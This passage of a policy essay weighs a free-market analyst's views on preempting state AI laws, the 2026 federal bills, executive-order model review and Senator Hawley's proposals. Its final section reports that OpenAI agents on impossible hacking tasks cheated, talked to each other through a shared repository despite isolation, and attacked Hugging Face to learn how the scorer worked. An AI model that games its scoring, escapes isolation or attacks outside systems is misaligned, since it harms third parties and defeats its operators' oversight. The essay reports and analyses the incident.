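Senate rules let a budget bill pass with 51 votes instead of 60, but only if its provisions concern spending or debt, so the House had tied the moratorium to $500 million for AI at the Commerce Department. Melugin warned that Senate leaders cared more about the tax cuts and might trade the moratorium away to win a reluctant senator's vote. It failed a little differently. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save it by agreeing with Senator Marsha Blackburn to limit it to five years and add exceptions for children's online safety and copyright. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium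 for Now* reported. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right, and the headline on CEI's statement, which describes the order as preempting state regulation, is wrong. The task force can sue, but to block a state law, a judge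 must find that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed few statutes on AI.

Melugin welcomed Trump's order after objecting to Biden's on procedural grounds, which looks inconsistent. In her defense, Biden's order put duties directly on companies, while Trump's directs the government to challenge state laws in court. She also said on the radio that lasting preemption would probably need an act of Congress. But she did not object to the order's threat to withhold broadband money, which puts pressure on states before any judge has ruled.

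### What the state laws require

Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of bills. Neil Chilson told the April hearing that states had introduced more than 900 since January. Most bills never become law, and counts of actual laws vary with the definition. Melugin's article counted 42 California AI laws between 2015 and 2024, while CEI's post on the moratorium counted 18. These counts are less useful than knowing which companies the main laws cover and what those companies must do.

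Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier models. California passed its law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and convened a working group to study the question, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The dates and deadlines below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Colorado's 2024 law, which applied to AI in general, is included for contrast.

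| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
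| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems | Document the system, analyze its risks, disclose its use | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |

Most of Melugin's small-firm argument does not apply to New York's RAISE Act because of the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The small developer in the licensing example above, with $10 million in revenue, would have to grow fiftyfold before the act covered it. California imposes some lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model, on any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, but few start-ups can afford that much computing. If three state laws each cost a company just over the revenue threshold $5 million a year, the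 total would be 3% of its revenue. That is a real cost, but a company of that size is much larger than the garage start-ups Melugin described to Congress.

The three laws also don't differ very much. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described the New York bill as similar to California's before New York enacted it. A company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Illinois adds an audit requirement, but it doesn't contradict the other two laws.

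Colorado's law was a much better target for free-market criticism. It applied both to developers, who build AI systems, and to "deployers", the businesses that use them. It classed a system as high-risk if the system made or significantly influenced a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Unlike New York's law, it had no revenue threshold. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some duties, but a small company that built hiring software had no such exemption.

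Suppose that company has $5 million in annual revenue and sells in every state. If all fifty states had their own version of Colorado's law, and each cost $40,000 a year to follow, the total would be $2 million, or 40% of revenue. If the other 49 instead copied Colorado closely, so that each added only $2,000, the total would be $138,000, or just under 3%. The cost depends much more on how far the laws differ than on how many there are. Melugin's numbers are based on the first case, and Schruers's warning that states may define AI products differently is some evidence for it.

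Colorado's legislature then replaced the law, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14, 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, but no court had ruled by then. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado reconsidered a burdensome law before it took effect, without any act of Congress, though Melugin could fairly say that federal pressure helped.

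### Objections to preemption

When Congress has displaced state law, it has usually put a federal rule in its place. For example, states generally can't add their own safety requirements for medical devices, but the Food and Drug Administration has rules for them. Democrats who opposed the 2025 moratorium said it offered nothing comparable. Melugin would reply that general law still applies, and in the radio interview she said states would keep their authority over fraud, privacy, consumer protection and criminal misuse. But general law mostly works after someone has been harmed, while SB 53, unlike fraud law, requires a developer to describe its precautions beforehand.

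The Constitution also limits how Congress can ban state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot give orders to state legislatures. To count as preemption, a federal provision must give private parties a right or a duty. The Court looks at a provision's effect more than its wording. It has accepted the law that bars states from regulating airline fares because that law in effect gives airlines a right to set their own. A moratorium on state AI laws might survive if courts read it as giving AI developers a similar right. It would be safer if Congress stated that right explicitly, and safer still if Congress also set some federal rule for developers to follow.

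Melugin's knowledge argument is a problem for her here. If officials cannot foresee which AI problems will turn out to be real, that is a good reason to let several states try different rules and watch the results. A ten-year ban also relies on a forecast that no state will need a new AI rule in that time. Chilson, her ally at the hearing, unintentionally gave an example of the benefit of state experiments when he praised a Utah program. It gives companies with new AI products relief from some rules while they and the legislators learn about the risks. He thought the program might work well at the federal level, but Congress could hardly copy it if Utah had not been free to try it.

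Melugin can answer that state experiments also affect companies in other states. A bad law in Utah burdens an Ohio company that sells there, and one in California burdens nearly every developer. This is a good reason for Congress to stop states from regulating how companies build models, since they build them once for the whole country. It is a weaker reason to stop a state from regulating how its own employers and landlords use models.

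Some of the most determined opponents of preemption are Republicans. MacKenzie reported in *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium* that state lawmakers from Utah, South Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Montana held a press conference against the moratorium during the 2025 fight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the December 2026 debate. He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to them and have Washington deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is close to the division Melugin described on the radio, but Fiefia expects the federal government to act on catastrophic risks, and Melugin has proposed no federal rule for those risks. Fiefia's own bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

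Because Melugin warns about rent seeking, it also matters who is asking for preemption. Schruers's group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard, and its members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Start-ups also gain when they have fewer laws to follow, so the group's support doesn't make preemption a favor to incumbents. But when a state law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, only those companies gain directly from its removal.

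### The federal bills of 2026

The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The bills that followed proposed heavier regulation. In June, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main concession to the industry was a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would create duties covering transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because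 it displaced too much state law.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI. This is the opposite of what Melugin's case calls for, because the bill would displace the state laws that spare small firms and leave room for laws like Colorado's, which did not spare them.

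The proposal would also create much of what Melugin opposes. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules, receive incident reports, and license the organizations that check the largest developers' precautions. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These powers stop short of AI licensing, and the government would have to justify any suspension at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. These limits partly meet Melugin's demand that the state prove its case. But the office would still have broad discretion over a few very large companies, and she has warned of political motives and regulatory capture in such arrangements.

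A Senate draft reported in September went further. It would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The federal standard that best fits Melugin's other views would be shorter than any of these. Congress could give developers a right to build and release general-purpose models free of state rules aimed at AI, while leaving the general law in force. Existing agencies, state attorneys general and the courts would enforce that law. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, is a precedent. It overrides inconsistent state law, and Congress created no agency to run it. An AI statute of this kind would be consistent with Melugin's opposition to a new regulator and would probably satisfy *Murphy*. Like her case against licensing, it would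 not address harm that cannot be undone. She could address such harm by accepting a single federal duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, which an existing department could enforce, but she has not proposed one.

No such bill is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. At the end of November there was still no preemption statute, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control the House, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Melugin would find that worse than no bill, since developers would answer to a new federal regulator and still have to follow the strictest states' laws.

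## Federal review of AI models under President Trump

President Trump's first AI plan gave Melugin much of what she wanted. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directed federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hold back AI, promised faster permits for data centers, and discouraged federal spending in states with burdensome AI laws. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*, Melugin called it "a mixed bag". She liked the resistance to state regulation and the review of FTC actions that might discourage investment. But she said the administration placed "too much faith in what can be predicted and funded efficiently", extending her 2023 argument about foresight to subsidies.

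The plan also limited government purchases of language models to those that officials judge free of ideological bias. Melugin thought it reasonable to get "woke" features out of AI, but asked who would distinguish bias from minority opinion. In a radio interview that month, she called the goal of certifying "unbiased" AI subjective and a possible threat to free speech, according to *White House AI Strategy Garners Praise and Caution From Tech Policy Expert*, a summary by Chicago's Morning Answer. She said users should decide what they trust. She evidently distrusts officials' political motives even in an administration she mostly supports.

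In October 2025 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2025) responded to a White House request for ideas on regulatory reform. Melugin signed the comments with Alex Reinauer, a research fellow, though they present CEI's views, not those of any employee. The comments put federal preemption first and then dealt mostly with antitrust. In December 2024 enforcers had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and CEI asked for new ones that would cover joint work on AI safety and security. That request bears on the antitrust exemption that AI companies sought in 2026. The comments did not discuss government review of AI models.

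### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Federal review of AI models came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

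The White House settled on a milder executive order and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on May 21, but Trump called it off at the last minute. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. *Noteworthy* (2026), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned him about burdensome rules. The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days.

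The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review process, including a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. Participation was voluntary, and under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

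The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as many press reports said. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the government and a developer could therefore limit a model to those partners indefinitely. The order also has no procedure for a company that disagrees with the government about whether its model is covered.

Melugin's reaction appeared the same day in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. In two sentences, she said that the order "wisely stops short" of a compulsory license but could still lead to overreach, and that Congress should think carefully about how to balance safety with innovation. She did not say which provisions worried her. In a longer statement on the same page, her colleague Wayne Crews objected to the government's role in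 identifying frontier models and selecting partners, which he feared would become "industrial policy by another name". Melugin's statement does not include his broader argument about government and favored companies growing together.

### Whether voluntary review became licensing

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to the statement, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also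 do.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it not to launch more widely. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then the administration had also lifted the controls on Anthropic, which had added safeguards.

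Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considers FDA-style approval a bad model for AI but thought this system was worse in some ways. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a process created by Congress would include published reasons and a way to appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and no company knew what standard it had to meet. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion.

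Melugin had warned of overreach in a two-sentence statement ten days before it happened. Her older worry about political motives also looks more justified after the ban. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute led to the ban, and the Center for American Progress conceded that another administration might have done the same. But when officials give no public reasons, outsiders can't rule out a connection.

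However, the June 2 order did not cause the ban. The Commerce Department relied on export powers it already had, and the agencies still had 50 days left to design the voluntary process. Section 3(c) did not protect Anthropic either, because it only governs how one section of the order is read and does not limit anyone's powers. Londoño's inference that companies will suffer if they refuse the tests is also weak, because Anthropic had not refused. By its own account, it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. OpenAI's limited launch is better evidence of pressure, since the company complied with a mere request soon after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

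The episode is more of a problem for the other half of Melugin's statement, her approval of an order without licensing. Without a licensing system, developers were still not free to release their models, and they had no published standard or formal appeal. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear criteria and limits the regulators. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute. Melugin asked Congress to deliberate, but did not say what it should enact. She could oppose licensing and still support a law that made officials give written reasons for restricting a model and let the developer go to court within days.

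Other critics thought the order was too weak. In the CSIS analysis, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams doubted it would change much, because the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. After the canceled signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that an order deferential enough to disclaim any mandatory authority "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". These judgments came before June 12, when the government showed that it could act forcefully. But the calls fit Melugin's account of regulatory capture fairly well, since the companies subject to a rule were well placed to soften it before it was issued.

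### The reply to Senator Hawley

Some Republicans wanted much more than a voluntary review. Hawley (2026), in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, argued on June 9 that government must shape AI's effects on jobs, data centers and child safety. He began with Festus, Missouri, where the council approved a $6 billion data center and voters then unseated every incumbent up for reelection. Melugin answered him on the radio that week. *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, summarizes her response.

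Melugin accepted that Hawley's concerns were real. But she compared him to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, saying he likes big government when he is the one running it, and that such politicians oversell their ability to foresee the future or remove risk. Hawley was worried about workers who can't follow investment to a new town or industry. Melugin talked about economic growth, and agreed with the host that raising it from 2% to 2.5% a year would do a lot for Social Security and Medicare. That extra half point would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, but it would not by itself help the workers Hawley was worried about.

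She said much of the concern about data centers' water use rests on incorrect information and that they use about as much as a golf course. The comparison is roughly right for one average site. Google reported in 2022 that its average data center used 450,000 gallons a day, or about 164 million a year, and its figures imply about 148 million a year for a golf course in the Southwest. But Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 1 billion gallons in 2024, nearly seven times as much as one of those courses.

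Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, around 3% of what American golf courses use. Generating their electricity took another 211 billion gallons. Melugin is therefore right that water is a small national problem, though a town next to a very large site has good reason to ask about it. She also said the industry is moving to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water. That usually takes more electricity, and Festus residents had also asked about their power bills.

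Hawley's strongest example was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling. Melugin called the wish to regulate understandable but said effective rules are much harder to write than Hawley admits. Age verification, the most common proposal, would require adults to prove their age too, so companies would collect identifying information from nearly every American who wants to use a chatbot. Hackers would want that information, and she thought the requirement probably violates the First Amendment.

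Hawley's article doesn't mention age verification, but his GUARD Act required it as introduced, so Melugin's objection is fair. In 2025 hackers obtained about 70,000 images of identity documents from a contractor for the chat service Discord, including documents that users had sent to prove their age. Her constitutional point is less certain because the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, although chatbots carry much speech that minors have a right to read.

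Melugin's main answer was that parents protect children best, because they know their own child and already have controls on phones and other devices. According to CEI, she has also opposed the KIDS Act, a package the House passed in 2026, for replacing parents' judgment with regulators'. But parents can supervise only what they know about, and the Raines say that ChatGPT helped their son hide his distress. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. This supports her view that companies respond to problems under existing law, though the response came after a death.

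Her argument about foresight is weak against the GUARD Act, which would punish companies whose products coach children toward self-harm. Hawley was responding to harm that families had already described to his subcommittee, and in 2023 Melugin had recommended dealing with problems as they arise. She can still argue that the bill is a bad remedy, but not that it is premature.

Melugin ended by arguing that companies have their own reasons to be careful. She cited Anthropic's staged release of its new model and said that no AI billionaire will be enjoying a yacht while civilization collapses. Days later, the government pulled that model from the market because it considered the safeguards inadequate. Her argument about billionaires works for a disaster that executives can see coming, but less well for a small risk that every company takes because its competitors do. An executive who takes that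 risk keeps most of the gain and bears only part of the expected loss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days.

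OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one of these began looking for ways to cheat. The agents should have been isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages in a shared software repository, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The researchers cautioned that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

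Melugin trusts companies because they have customers and reputations to protect. Anthropic's staged release shows those incentives working, because the company was about to put a product before the public. OpenAI's agents, however, attacked another company during an internal test. OpenAI had plenty of reasons to avoid such an embarrassment, but according to California's later lawsuit, it says it learned of the attack days afterward, from Hugging Face.

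Some evidence also supports Melugin's case. OpenAI brought in independent researchers while it was still investigating, and invited them back twice when they needed more data. The June federal review would have missed the problem because it covers models that a company plans to release, a gap that James Sanders of CNAS had pointed out the day after Trump signed the order. The release license that Altman proposed in 2023 would have missed it too. Only a rule about how companies train and test models could have prevented the attack, and an official would have had to anticipate this failure, or at least poor isolation and monitoring.

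On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

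Advocates of light-touch governance usually prefer to address harm through lawsuits after the fact. Bonta, an existing official, sued about four months after the attack and did not need an AI agency to do so. He used California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, the second of which dates from 1872. The preemption Melugin favors would probably allow such a suit, because she wants states to keep their power over consumer protection and misuse. If Bonta wins, she can argue that existing law was enough.

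Whether liability is enough depends on how often careless companies end up paying. Suppose better monitoring costs an AI company $30 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million and outsiders $5 billion. The monitoring saves outsiders an expected $100 million a year but the company only $10 million, so without liability the company won't buy it. If the company sees at least a 20% chance that a court will make it pay outsiders' losses in full, its expected saving covers the $30 million cost. Below 20%, lawsuits may compensate some victims, but the company still won't buy the monitoring that would prevent the accident.

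This reasoning fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, since no court can collect the rest. Hugging Face survived and could identify its attacker, but the victims of a pandemic might not be able to do either. Nuisance law is also vague, and Bonta is asking for an injunction, which could leave a judge supervising how OpenAI tests its models. Someone who distrusts officials' discretion might consider that little better than a regulator. Melugin has also been skeptical of some suits against technology companies. She titled a *National Review* article on a trial over social media harms "Chasing Platforms Instead of Ambulances", though that case raised free speech questions that a hacking case doesn't.
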